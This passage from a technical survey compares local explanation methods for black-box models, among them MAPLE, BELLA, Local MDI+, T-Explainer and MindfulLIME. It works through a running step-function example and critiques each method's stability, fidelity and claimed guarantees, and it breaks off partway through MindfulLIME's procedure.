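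Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, did measure it. They tested SLIM, which is what Hu and colleagues called LIME-SUP in a later paper, and repeated each experiment 100 times on newly drawn data. In one scenario the true function was x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, and the black-box model was again a boosted ensemble. When they allowed a split only if it reduced the error by at least 10%, SLIM produced 2 to 14 leaves, depending on the run. A target instance could therefore share its explanation with about half the dataset in one run and with a small fraction in another.

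The shape of the function seems to matter most for SLIM's stability. The method is stable when the model has distinct regions. In a scenario where a yes-or-no feature switched the slope of another, it found four leaves in every run at a 5% threshold. An interaction like 3x₂x₃ changes gradually, so a tree needs many splits to approximate it, and no split point is much better than its neighbours.

The later paper, *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), also allows curved effects in the leaves. If the curves fit well, any remaining error must come from interactions between features, so the tree splits only where one feature changes the effect of another. Our example has no interactions, so a surrogate with curves could fit all 24 rows without a split, and its curve for x₁ would have the correct slope of 2 at the target. A flexible enough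 surrogate can therefore give a correct local answer even over a wide region, although a curve is harder to read than a number.

In a much larger comparison, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, applied twelve methods to random forests on 11 simulations and 67 benchmark datasets. They found that SLIM was the best overall at reproducing a forest's numerical predictions. They had to cap it at ten splits because of its computation time and required about a tenth of the training rows in each leaf, so this is evidence about broad regions. They also warn that a surrogate with a high R² can still give a wrong explanation, because it can match a forest's predictions while relying on different variables.

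### Shared leaves in a random forest (MAPLE)

When a single tree defines the neighbourhoods, two rows on either side of a split have no influence on each other's explanations, even if both lie close to the threshold. In *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) make these boundaries more gradual by using many trees. Their method, MAPLE, trains a random forest to imitate the black-box model and treats two rows as close if they often land in the same leaf.

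Let K be the number of trees. For tree k, let cₖ(xᵢ, x) equal 1 if training row xᵢ is in the same leaf as the target instance x, and 0 otherwise, and let numₖ(x) be the number of training rows in that leaf. The weight of row xᵢ is

w(xᵢ, x) = (1/K) · Σₖ cₖ(xᵢ, x) / numₖ(x).

Each tree has an equal share of a total weight of 1 and divides it evenly among the rows in the target's leaf. MAPLE then fits a linear regression to the black-box model's predictions by weighted least squares, with these weights in place of LIME's distance kernel. Plumb and colleagues took the weighting from SILO, an earlier method for making predictions with local regressions.

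Suppose a forest of three trees has learned our example function. All three trees split first between x₁ = 2 and x₁ = 8. On the left side, Tree 1 then splits at x₂ = 1, Tree 2 at x₁ = 1.5, and Tree 3 at both. The target (1, 0.9) lands in leaves with 6, 8 and 4 rows.

| Training rows | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Weight per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 or 1, x₂ = 0.4 or 0.8 (4 rows) | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.181 |
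| x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0.4 or 0.8 (2 rows) | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |
| x₁ = 0 or 1, x₂ = 1.2 or 1.6 (4 rows) | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.042 |
| The other 14 rows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the top row, the weight is (1/6 + 1/8 + 1/4)/3 = 0.181. The weighted regression gives a slope of 1.60 for x₁ and 2.46 for x₂.

The slope for x₂ comes entirely from Tree 2, the only tree whose leaf extends past the step. Without that tree, the slope would be exactly 0, as in LIME-SUP. Whether a tree splits at the step depends partly on the rows and features it drew at random during training, so MAPLE's explanation does too. Using only three trees exaggerates the effect. With several hundred, the proportion that split at the step would vary less from one forest to another. MAPLE still moves the randomness from the perturbations to the training of the forest. Once the forest is trained, the weights and the regression are deterministic,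 and every user of that stored forest gets the same explanation. Retraining it with another seed can change all the explanations together, so the objection to fixing LIME's seed applies here too, though less strongly.

MAPLE also chooses features, using the same ones for every explanation. It scores each feature by how much the trees' first splits on it reduce the prediction error, then keeps the d highest-scoring features, picking d by accuracy on a validation set. In our forest every first split is on x₁, so x₂ scores 0, although x₂ is what matters just above the target. If validation favoured d = 1, the explanation would drop x₂ and give x₁ a slope of 1.48. This seems to be a weakness in the design, because a feature that matters only in a small region can disappear from the explanations of instances there.

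### What MAPLE does near a jump

Plumb and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with jumps. A neighbourhood that takes account of the model's outputs tends to stop at the jump, so the regression misses it, as with LIME-SUP's slope of 0. If the neighbourhood is based on distance alone, it includes both sides and the regression fits badly, as with DLIME's slope of 3.

Their remedy is to inspect the weights. Near a jump, the rows with the most weight are no longer centred on the target instance. In our example, rows with x₂ of 0.8 or less carry 83% of the weight, although the target's x₂ is 0.9, which suggests a border just above 0.9. Plumb and colleagues tested this on 200 points with five features, only one of which affected the output. When the output was a straight line, the 20 most heavily weighted rows were roughly centred on the target and shifted smoothly as it moved. When it was a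 step function, they were off-centre and changed abruptly at each step. The diagnostic is useful, but it is a lot of work for a user who wanted a short list of reasons.

They also objected to the usual fidelity measure, which compares the surrogate with the model only at the target instance. A surrogate with every slope at 0 and an intercept equal to the model's output would score perfectly without explaining anything. They instead drew five random points around each test instance and measured the surrogate's error at those points.

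With a support vector regression as the black-box model, MAPLE had a lower error than LIME on seven of eight public datasets. On the Housing data, for example, the errors were 0.206 and 0.366, in units of the output's standard deviation. LIME did better on Crimes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test points in these comparisons had a standard deviation of 0.1 around the target. At 0.25, MAPLE's error was significantly lower on four datasets and LIME's on the three with the most features (70 to 103).

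Plumb and colleagues consider 0.25 unreasonably wide in so many dimensions. They may be right, but the reversal shows that a method's fidelity score depends partly on whether its neighbourhood matches the evaluator's. They don't report how much MAPLE's explanations change when the forest is retrained.

### A search over neighbourhood sizes (BELLA)

Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023), in *BELLA*, wanted explanations that apply to many instances. They argue that it is more helpful to learn that people with a body mass index over 25 and high blood sugar generally have a high risk of diabetes than to learn which of your own exact measurements led to a prediction. Their method, BELLA (Black-box model Explanations by Local Linear Approximations), is for models that predict a number, and it works as follows:

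1. Standardise the numerical features and sort the training rows by distance from the target instance.
2. Take the nearest rows, starting with at least twice as many rows as there are features.
3. Remove features that the others can almost reproduce, select among the rest with the Lasso, and fit an ordinary regression on those that remain.
4. Score the fit, enlarge the neighbourhood and repeat until it includes all the training data.
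5. Present the regression with the best score, along with the number of rows it applies to.

The score starts from a measure of agreement,

ℜ = 1 − δ/μ.

Here δ is the mean squared error of the regression, and μ is the average squared difference over all pairs of a fitted value and a model output, matched or not. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means that the regression does no better than a random pairing. BELLA maximises the lower end of a confidence interval for ℜ,

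1 − (δ + t·s/√n)/μ,

where n is the number of rows, s is the standard deviation of the squared errors, and t is the critical value of the t-distribution. The margin t·s/√n shrinks as n grows, so a larger neighbourhood can win even if its average fit is slightly worse.

The model's outputs affect only where BELLA's search stops. Rows join the neighbourhood in order of distance alone, so BELLA can't exclude a row across a step in the model's output while including more distant rows, as a tree can.

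μ also tends to raise the score of large neighbourhoods, because it grows with the spread of the outputs. This can matter more than the margin. In our example, the 12 rows nearest the target are DLIME's left cluster. If we skip the feature selection, their regression has a mean squared error of 0.67 and a score of 0.88. The regression on all 24 rows has a mean squared error of 43 but a score of 0.98, because the outputs range from 0 to 103. BELLA would therefore choose the whole dataset and give x₁ a slope of 10 at a point where the true slope is 2.

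Both regressions predict 2.87 at the target, where f is 1. They would score equally on a fidelity test at the target alone, which is the weakness Plumb and colleagues warned about.

BELLA has no random step. It forms its cross-validation groups from adjacent rows, without shuffling. It can be slow, because it must fit a regression at every neighbourhood size it considers. Radulovic and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood in steps of 10%, and the median explanation took 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.2 for LIME. But on a dataset with 81 features, BELLA took 242 seconds and LIME took 22.

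### General explanations and local ones

Radulovic and colleagues compared BELLA with LIME, MAPLE and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a widely used method that divides a prediction among the features with a formula from game theory. They used twelve datasets with 167 to 21,262 rows, and a neural network with one hidden layer as the black-box model. These are the averages over the datasets, with the error rescaled to make it comparable between them:

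| Measure | LIME | MAPLE | BELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the target instance | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Training rows the explanation applies to | 3.8% | 24.6% | 49.5% |
| Robustness, 5 nearest neighbours | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Robustness, 20 nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

SHAP's contributions always add up to the prediction, so its error is 0, but they apply only to the row being explained. Robustness here is one minus the average relative difference between the coefficients of neighbouring instances.

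MAPLE follows the model most closely at the target, while BELLA gives the most general and robust explanations. The trade-off resembles the one in LIME's kernel width, but here a wide region has the further advantage that its explanation covers many real instances. A wide region also keeps the explanation stable as the target moves, since most of the rows stay the same. As with a wide kernel, the drawback is that the regression averages in behaviour unrelated to the target.

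On the Wind dataset, BELLA chose 100% of the training rows for every test instance, so its "local" explanation was a single global regression. Its robustness was 0.99, as expected when every instance gets almost the same explanation. (It may have fallen short of 1 because the cross-validation groups change with the order of the rows.) The regression still had a lower error than LIME, at 1.69 against 2.52, so the neural network may have been close to linear on this data. But MAPLE's error was 1.15, which suggests that there was also local behaviour that a narrower explanation could capture. We can't tell from the high robustness whether the near-linearity or the local behaviour matters more.

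The coverage figures somewhat overstate MAPLE's coverage, because they count every row with any weight. In our three-tree example, MAPLE gives weight to 10 of the 24 rows, but the weights are so uneven that these rows are equivalent to about seven equally weighted ones. The robustness measure may also favour short explanations, if it counts a feature absent from both of the explanations being compared as agreement. On the largest dataset, BELLA used 14 of the 81 features and MAPLE used all of them. Radulovic and colleagues give another reason for the difference in robustness, which is that BELLA's neighbourhoods have sharp borders while MAPLE's are weighted.

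BELLA was also tested on a linear regression, where the correct explanation is known. The true coefficients are the same everywhere, so using a wide neighbourhood does not make the explanation less accurate. On average, BELLA recovered 85% of the five most important features. It probably missed some of the rest because it removes overlapping features.

MASALA fits its regression to the training rows that share the target's range of roughly linear behaviour on every feature, so the size of the neighbourhood varies with the model. On the jet-engine data, Anwar and colleagues report an average error at the target of 35.9 for MASALA, compared with at least 67.0 for LIME and at least 60.5 for CHILLI at every kernel width they tried. On the weather data, LIME's error was 0.00 at its narrowest width and MASALA's was 0.50. However, LIME's explanations at that width varied widely from run to run,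 with a consistency of 0.54 out of 1, while MASALA's were identical each time. An explanation can therefore have zero error at the target even when its coefficients mean very little. The comparison covers only 20 instances per dataset.

MASALA finds its ranges one feature at a time, so it can miss interactions. If the output is x₁·x₂ and both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output is flat in each feature, so neither average shows where the behaviour changes. LIME-SUP would do better here because a single split at x₁ = 0 lets it fit a negative slope for x₂ on one side and a positive slope on the other, which raises the R² of its regressions from 0 to 0.75.

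The right neighbourhood width depends on the purpose of the explanation. A bank that wants to know whether its model treats older customers differently needs a region with many customers in it. A customer who asks what would have changed her own result needs to know how the model behaves near her application, which a regression on half the dataset describes poorly.

### Reading a forest's own splits (Local MDI+)

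If the black-box model is a random forest whose trees are accessible, there is no need to grow another forest. *Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) calculates the importance of each feature for a single instance from the splits of the existing forest. MDI stands for *mean decrease in impurity*, a standard measure of how much the splits on a feature reduce a forest's prediction error.

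The method relies on a known equivalence between trees and regressions. For a split s that sends N_L training rows to the left and N_R to the right, define

ψ(x; s) = N_R / √(N_L·N_R) if x goes left, −N_L / √(N_L·N_R) if x goes right, and 0 if x never reaches the split.

An ordinary regression of the outcomes on these variables, with one variable per split, makes exactly the same predictions as the tree. Each split therefore contributes its coefficient times its ψ to the prediction, and a feature's share is the sum of the contributions from all the splits on it. For the tree on 12 rows in the previous section, this gives −0.67 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂, the same as DLIME-Tree's decision-path decomposition.

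Local MDI+ modifies the regression to correct known biases of MDI. It adds the raw value of every feature the tree uses, so the regression can represent smooth trends as well as steps. It also includes the rows left out of the tree's random training sample, and penalises large coefficients to limit overfitting. It then averages the contributions over all the trees and ranks the features by absolute value. The method uses no perturbations and does not require choosing a neighbourhood. The remaining randomness is in the forest, which is part of the model being explained.

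Liang and colleagues compared Local MDI+ with LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for trees) and Local MDI, an older method without these corrections. They used six regression and six classification datasets. For each training row, they kept only the features that a method ranked highest, replaced the others with their averages, retrained the forest, and measured its performance on the original test set. When they kept the top 10% of features, Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.25, LIME 2.17, TreeSHAP 2.83 and Local MDI 3.75. At 40%, Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.08, LIME 2.33 and TreeSHAP 3.08.

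Liang and colleagues also trained five forests with different seeds and counted how many different features each method selected for the same instance. Local MDI+ selected the fewest. This is a harder test than repeating an explanation of one fixed model. MAPLE should be tested this way too because it depends on its forest, but they did not include it.

The results are good evidence that Local MDI+ finds features that help predict the outcome, but weaker evidence that it is faithful to the forest. Its regression fits the true outcomes rather than the forest's predictions, so with the added terms and the penalty, its contributions no longer sum to the forest's prediction. The retraining test also favours features that carry information about the outcome, whether or not the original forest relied on them. If a forest rejects a loan application because of a feature that has no real connection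 with default, Local MDI+ could give that feature little weight, and the applicant would not learn why she was rejected.

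## A Taylor expansion around the instance (T-Explainer)

DLIME, MAPLE and BELLA need enough training rows near the target instance to fit a regression, but estimating a derivative requires none. A derivative is the rate at which the model's output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, and two queries, one on either side of the target, are enough to approximate it. Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues (2024) built *T-Explainer* from derivatives to avoid the instability of LIME and SHAP.

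### From the series to the attributions

A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point using its derivatives at that point. To first order,

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)·hᵢ,

where x is the target instance and hᵢ is a small change in feature i. The right-hand side is linear in the changes, so it can serve as a surrogate with the derivatives as its coefficients. T-Explainer presents ∂f/∂xᵢ as the importance of feature i. If f is smooth, the error shrinks with the square of the distance, so halving the displacement cuts it to about a quarter.

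For the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3·[x₂ > 1] at (1, 0.9), the exact derivatives are 2 and 0. If x₁ rises by 0.1, the expansion predicts 1.2, and the true output is 1.21. If x₂ rises by 0.2, the expansion predicts no change, but the output jumps from 1 to 4.

A derivative is a rate per unit of a feature, so its size depends on whether we measure income in dollars or in thousands of dollars. Taylor series can also produce contributions, which don't depend on the unit. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes expanding f around a reference point and multiplying each feature's derivative there by the feature's distance from the reference. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) adds higher-order terms, which it separates into effects of single features and interactions between features.

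Suppose the reference point in our example is (2, 0.8), where f is 4. The first-order term for x₁ is 4 × (−1) = −4 and the second-order term is +1. They add up to −3, which is the difference between the two outputs. If the reference is instead (2, 1.2), on the other side of the step, the output difference is −6 but the terms still add up to −3. More terms would not help, because every derivative of a step is 0 away from the step. T-Explainer doesn't need a reference point, but its attributions are rates rather than shares of an output.

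### Choosing the step

T-Explainer can't differentiate a black-box model directly, so it uses *central differences*. It moves one feature up and down by a step h, keeps the others fixed, and computes

φᵢ = [f(x with xᵢ + h) − f(x with xᵢ − h)] / 2h.

For a smooth function, the error is proportional to h². Very small steps are still risky, because the two outputs become so similar that rounding errors dominate their difference. These are the results for the running example:

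| Step h | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The slope for x₁ is 2 at any step size. For x₂, a step of 0.05 stays below the jump, while a step of 0.2 crosses it and gives 3/0.4 = 7.5. With a step just above 0.1, the slope is almost 15. The explanation therefore depends on the step size, as LIME's depends on the kernel width.

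Finite differences can also be less robust than LIME. With a step of 0.2, the slope for x₂ is 7.5 for any target instance with x₂ between 0.8 and 1.2, and 0 outside that range. LIME's large-sample slope changes smoothly as the target moves, because its random points thin out gradually with distance.

T-Explainer chooses h by binary search, with the smallest distance between any two training rows as the minimum. For each candidate, it computes all the slopes, moves every feature by h at once, and checks how well the linear formula recovers f(x) from the output at the new point. It tries a smaller step if the squared error exceeds a threshold and a larger one otherwise, until the error settles. It also guards against steps at which the matrix of derivatives loses rank, which for a single output means every slope is 0.

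This search looks for steps at which f appears linear, so it avoids jumps when the training data allow a small enough step. In the 24 training rows from the DLIME example, the closest rows are 0.4 apart, so every allowed step crosses the jump and fails the check. The search shrinks h towards 0.4, which gives x₂ a slope of 3.75. Suppose we add a row at (0, 0.45), which is 0.05 from an existing row. If the largest step is 1 and the threshold is the square of the smallest step, the search settles at about 0.09, and the slope for x₂ becomes 0, although the model and the target instance are unchanged. I would not want a bank's explanation to change because two other customers had similar incomes.

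### The number of queries

For each step size, central differences need two queries per feature, and the linearity check adds one more query. For a dataset with 28 features, such as one that Ortigossa and colleagues used, that is 57 queries per step size. A search over ten step sizes takes 571 queries, including one for the target itself, whereas LIME makes 5,000 by default for tabular data.

The advantage disappears as the number of features grows. With ten steps, T-Explainer passes 5,000 queries at about 250 features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a single step would take about 301,000 queries unless the method grouped the pixels first. LIME's query count doesn't depend on the number of features. However, *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) notes that LIME's total computation grows with the number of samples times the number of features.

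Ortigossa and colleagues compared running times on a neural network with 16 features. T-Explainer took about as long as KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a weighted regression to sampled combinations of features. SHAP's optimised default explainer was faster, and SHAP's exact explainer was much slower. They did not time LIME.

### The claimed properties

Ortigossa and colleagues claim that T-Explainer fully satisfies two of SHAP's three theoretical guarantees, *missingness* (a feature with no effect gets an attribution of 0) and *consistency* (if a feature has more effect in one model than in another, its attribution is higher in the first). They claim it satisfies the third, *local accuracy* (the attributions add up to the prediction), approximately.

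The argument for local accuracy has a mistake in it. T-Explainer's surrogate is

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ,

where z is the displacement from the target and φ₀ is the average prediction over the training data. SHAP uses this constant because its contributions measure differences from the average prediction. A Taylor expansion needs f(x) there instead. In our example, the average of f over the 24 training rows is 43.2, so the surrogate predicts 43.2 at the target itself, where f is 1. The error bound in the paper holds only with f(x) as the constant. The slopes themselves are unaffected.

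The paper's test of this property counts how often the attributions reconstruct the prediction to within 0.1. T-Explainer's attributions did so for 56% of instances on a synthetic dataset with four features and 49% on one with twenty. The figures for SHAP were 43% and 28%, although its contributions should add up to the prediction by construction, so the test may not be comparing the right quantities. Adding bare derivatives to an average prediction also makes little sense, because changing a feature's units changes the total.

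The claim about missingness is correct, because if the model ignores a feature, the two outputs are identical and the feature's attribution is exactly 0. But a feature that matters can also get 0, as x₂ does with a step of 0.05. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) makes this objection to estimated gradients in general, which violate an axiom called *sensitivity*, under which a feature should get a non-zero attribution if changing it changes the output.

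The proof of consistency fails. It assumes that small changes to a feature, in either direction, raise one model's output more than another's, and concludes that the first model has the larger derivative. But it divides an inequality by the change in the feature without reversing the inequality when that change is negative. The models x² and 0 are a counterexample. Moving away from x = 0 in either direction raises the first and leaves the second unchanged, yet both derivatives at 0 are 0. Derivatives can still be useful, but the comparison with SHAP's guarantees is weaker than the paper suggests.

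### Stability and fidelity in the experiments

Ortigossa and colleagues compared T-Explainer with LIME, SHAP and three gradient-based methods for neural networks, the best known of which is Integrated Gradients. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the target. The black-box models were neural networks with three or five hidden layers. They used the two synthetic datasets (1,000 rows each) and four real ones: Banknote (1,372 rows, 4 features), German Credit (1,000 rows, 9 features), HELOC (9,871 home-equity loan applications, 23 features) and HIGGS (98,050 simulated particle collisions, 28 features).

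The paper's main measure of robustness is instability, the relative change in the explanation divided by the relative change in the input after a slight perturbation, so lower is better. Fidelity is 1 minus the change in the predicted probability when all but a method's top-ranked features are set to zero, so higher is better. The table gives the mean instability and the fidelity with three features kept.

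| Dataset (hidden layers) | Instability: T-Explainer | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Fidelity: T-Explainer | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 4 features (3) | 5.97 | 127.1 | 19.33 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Synthetic, 20 features (3) | 26.2 | 125.6 | 28.35 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Banknote (3) | 3.09 | 9.34 | 1.54 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| German Credit (3) | 49.4 | 131.1 | 59.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
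| HELOC (3) | 8.49 | 3.84 | 4.21 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| HELOC (5) | 5.37 | 39.96 | 7.21 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| HIGGS (3) | 45.0 | 90.0 | 49.7 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HIGGS (5) | 57.7 | 130.8 | 101.1 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

T-Explainer was more stable than LIME in seven of the eight cases and more stable than Integrated Gradients in six. SHAP was far less stable than the other three on most of the datasets, with a mean above 4,000 on HIGGS. On the paper's measure of repeatability, T-Explainer and Integrated Gradients score a perfect 0 because they are deterministic.

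The instability scores make LIME look less robust than it is. LIME's random draw changes the explanation a little even when the input doesn't move, and dividing that change by a tiny movement gives a large number. A fixed seed would have separated the effect of the random draw from the effect of moving the input. The test also favors T-Explainer, because it moves the input by at most half the smallest distance between two rows, while T-Explainer's step is at least that distance. The moved input therefore always stays inside the window over which T-Explainer measured its slopes.

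The fidelity results are mixed. T-Explainer was more faithful than LIME in five cases, but LIME was the most faithful method on HIGGS, the largest dataset, with both networks and at every number of features reported. On Banknote, which has four features, keeping T-Explainer's top three preserved the prediction almost completely, while Integrated Gradients scored no better with three features than with one.

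The choice of test also affects which methods score best. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy and then altered the features each method had ranked lowest. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when those features were set to zero, but plain gradients and averaged gradients did best when small random noise was added instead. T-Explainer estimates a gradient, so a test that sets features to zero probably puts it at a disadvantage, which makes its scores against LIME somewhat more impressive. A user interested in small changes would learn more from the noise test, which the T-Explainer paper doesn't include.

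### Categories and stepped outputs

A category such as "owns a home" usually enters a model as a column of zeros and ones. The model's derivative with respect to that column has no obvious meaning, because the training data contains no values in between. Ortigossa and colleagues copy the training data and spread the zeros and ones over ranges with a radius of 0.1 around each value. They then continue training a copy of the model on the altered data and explain that copy instead of the original.

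This removes much of the method's appeal. Like DLIME, it needs the training data, and the user must also be able to retrain the model. The explanation describes the retrained copy, and although the paper reports that accuracy hardly changes, two models with the same accuracy can have different derivatives. Spreading the values and retraining also normally involve random draws. And because the altered data still has no values between 0.1 and 0.9, the slope near 1 may have little to do with how the prediction changes when someone stops owning a home.

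Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, use a simpler, direct comparison. They replace the instance's category with another one and record the change in the prediction. This takes one extra query per alternative category and no retraining. Like LIME, it can still produce unrealistic combinations of features.

Decision trees and forests are harder to handle because their outputs change in steps, so the derivative is 0 almost everywhere, even for important features. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses this zero gradient as an example of an explanation that conveys almost nothing. It rules out a split exactly through the target instance, but for any finite set of other points, every combination of predictions that was possible before is still possible.

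T-Explainer's finite step can cross a split in a tree, which an exact derivative can't do. On an ensemble of 500 boosted trees with twenty features, its mean instability was 29, compared with 38 for TreeSHAP and 144 for LIME. With four features, TreeSHAP was the most stable, at 38 compared with 111 for T-Explainer. Ortigossa and colleagues call the performance on trees "remarkable", but they report no fidelity scores for tree models. They also acknowledge that T-Explainer is not yet fully developed for trees and that finite differences become unstable near decision boundaries.

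Scholbeck and colleagues would abandon derivatives altogether and report the *forward marginal effect*,

f(x with xⱼ + h) − f(x),

together with the step h. They point out that although an exact derivative doesn't require a step, anyone who interprets it has to imagine one. In our example, the forward effect of x₂ is 3 for every step above 0.1, whereas the central-difference slope falls from almost 15 to 1.5 as the step grows from just above 0.1 to 1. "Raising x₂ by 0.2 raises the output by 3" is also easier to understand than a slope of 7.5, and it is exactly true.

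The step should be chosen to suit the question, such as one more kilogram of body weight, or the spread of the feature, such as one standard deviation. It should not move the instance outside the data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on values of x between −5 and 5, where the true relationship was quadratic. With a step of 1, the effects became erratic for instances above 4 because the forest had to predict outside its training range.

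A forward effect doesn't show how the model behaves between its two points, so it is paired with a non-linearity measure. This measure works like R² for the straight line between the two outputs, and a value of 1 means that the model follows the line exactly. For a step of 0.2 in our example, it is 0.997 for x₁ and 0.67 for x₂, so half the step in x₂ may not have half the effect.

### When a derivative and a regression agree

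LIME and T-Explainer produce closely related coefficients, although they seem to work very differently. Agarwal and colleagues compare their simplified LIME with SmoothGrad, which averages a neural network's gradient over random points near the target. If both methods draw their points from the same normal distribution, their coefficients converge to the same values as the number of samples grows.

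We can show this for one feature. Let a = x + σZ be a random point, with Z standard normal and φ its density. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to the density, and since φ′(z) = −zφ(z),

E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(x + σz)·φ(z) dz = (1/σ) ∫ f(x + σz)·z·φ(z) dz = cov(a, f(a)) / σ².

The left-hand side is SmoothGrad's average gradient, and the right-hand side is the slope of LIME's regression. With several features, the same step is called Stein's lemma.

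Integration by parts fails if f has a jump. Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, and their condition for Stein's lemma requires only that the derivative exists almost everywhere and has a finite average size. Our step function meets that condition, but SmoothGrad and LIME disagree on it. The gradient for x₂ is 0 at every point SmoothGrad could draw, so its average is 0 for any σ, while LIME's limit is 7.26 at σ = 0.1. The equivalence therefore holds for most neural networks, whose outputs are continuous, but not for decision trees or forests.

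Their experiments used small neural networks on a simulated dataset, a bankruptcy dataset and an online-shopping dataset. SmoothGrad's and LIME's explanations became nearly identical with as few as 100 samples. SmoothGrad settled faster, which makes sense because each gradient has a value for every feature, while each LIME query returns a single number. Their theoretical bounds on the number of samples grow with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of features for LIME.

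A central difference belongs to the same family. For a function without jumps,

[f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h = (1/2h) ∫ f′(x + t) dt, for t from −h to h,

so two queries give the exact average of the derivative over an interval. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) takes a similar view of explainers that perturb the input. It rewrites them as finite differences that smooth out the gradient's rapid fluctuations.

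Han and colleagues treat these methods as forms of *local function approximation*, in which each method chooses the simple model g that minimises an expected loss over a neighbourhood of the target. Simplified LIME and SmoothGrad use the same normal distribution as the neighbourhood. LIME's loss is the squared difference between the outputs of f and g, while SmoothGrad's uses their gradients instead. As σ shrinks to 0, SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient, which T-Explainer is designed to estimate. In this framework, a derivative is a local regression over an extremely small neighbourhood.

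It follows that the derivative and the regression agree when the gradient hardly changes across the neighbourhood:

- If f is linear or quadratic, the two are identical at any width, because the changes in the gradient on opposite sides of the target cancel. This is why x₁ has a slope of 2 throughout our example.
- If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, LIME's large-sample slopes differ from the exact gradient by at most βσ√d, where d is the number of features.
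- For x³, the exact derivative is 3x², the central difference is 3x² + h², and LIME's limit is 3x² + 3σ². The last two match if h is about 1.7 times σ.
- For x₁·x₂², T-Explainer gives x₁ a slope of x₂², while LIME gives x₂² + σ², because LIME varies both features together.

Günther and colleagues prove that limiting how fast a gradient changes also makes it informative. Limiting its size is not enough. The function x + 0.001·sin(1000x) never differs from the line x by more than 0.001, but its derivative swings between 0 and 2, so the exact derivative at one point is useless for describing the trend. A central difference with a step of 0.1 lies between 0.99 and 1.01. For an explanation, a wide-step difference can therefore be better than the exact derivative it is meant to approximate.

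Han and colleagues also prove a *no-free-lunch theorem* about neighbourhoods. Let D be the smallest worst-case loss that any model as simple as g can achieve over the whole input space. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its worst loss is at least D. To prove this, they find a point where the explanation does badly and build a neighbourhood that includes it. That point may be very far from the target, so the theorem doesn't show that an explanation will fail near the target. It does mean that there is no best explanation until a neighbourhood is specified, unless the model is simple enough for g to match it everywhere.

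T-Explainer's search picks one step and discards the slopes it computed at the others. Reporting several would be more useful. With 28 features, three step sizes take 168 queries, far fewer than LIME's 5,000. Slopes of 0, 7.5 and 3 at steps of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 would show that the model's response to x₂ changes somewhere between 0.05 and 0.2 away from the instance, which no single slope would show. Similar slopes at every step would suggest that LIME would give much the same answer, but wouldn't guarantee it, because moving one feature at a time can miss interactions.

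## A fixed traversal of image regions (MindfulLIME)

LIME groups an image's pixels into superpixels, which usually leaves 50 to 200 features. An image with d superpixels has 2^d on-off patterns, or *masks*. With 66 superpixels, there are about 74 billion billion masks, and LIME samples 1,000 of them by default. Querying the model on every mask is realistic only for a dozen or so superpixels.

Explanations vary because superpixels interact, so the effect of hiding one depends on which others the random draw has hidden. If each superpixel instead added a fixed amount to the model's output, almost any 1,000 masks would recover those amounts, despite being a tiny share of the possible masks. A linear surrogate for 66 superpixels has only 67 coefficients to estimate.

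Randomly masked images are also far from the original. LIME hides each superpixel independently with probability 1/2 (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). With 66 superpixels, it hides about 33 at a time, and fewer than one mask in 200 million hides ten or fewer. The distance weights hardly correct this, because at the default kernel width an image with half its superpixels hidden still has half the weight of the original.

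*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on a photograph of a hyena. LIME picked out a distinct region with 50 superpixels, but with 200 the model's outputs varied much less from mask to mask, and the coefficients became small and almost uniform. These results were averages over ten runs, so noise from random sampling was probably not the main cause. Their method still draws masks at random but varies how many superpixels are hidden, while MindfulLIME removes the random sampling.

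### Switching regions off in order

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2025), in *MindfulLIME*, treat the superpixels as the vertices of a graph, with an edge between any two that touch. Their method works as follows:

1. Switch off each superpixel alone, by filling it with its own average colour, and query the classifier.
2. If the probability of the class being explained stays above a threshold, keep the image as a sample. Otherwise, discard it and delete that superpixel from the graph.
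3. Extend each kept sample by switching off a neighbour of the superpixel that was switched off last, and apply the same test.
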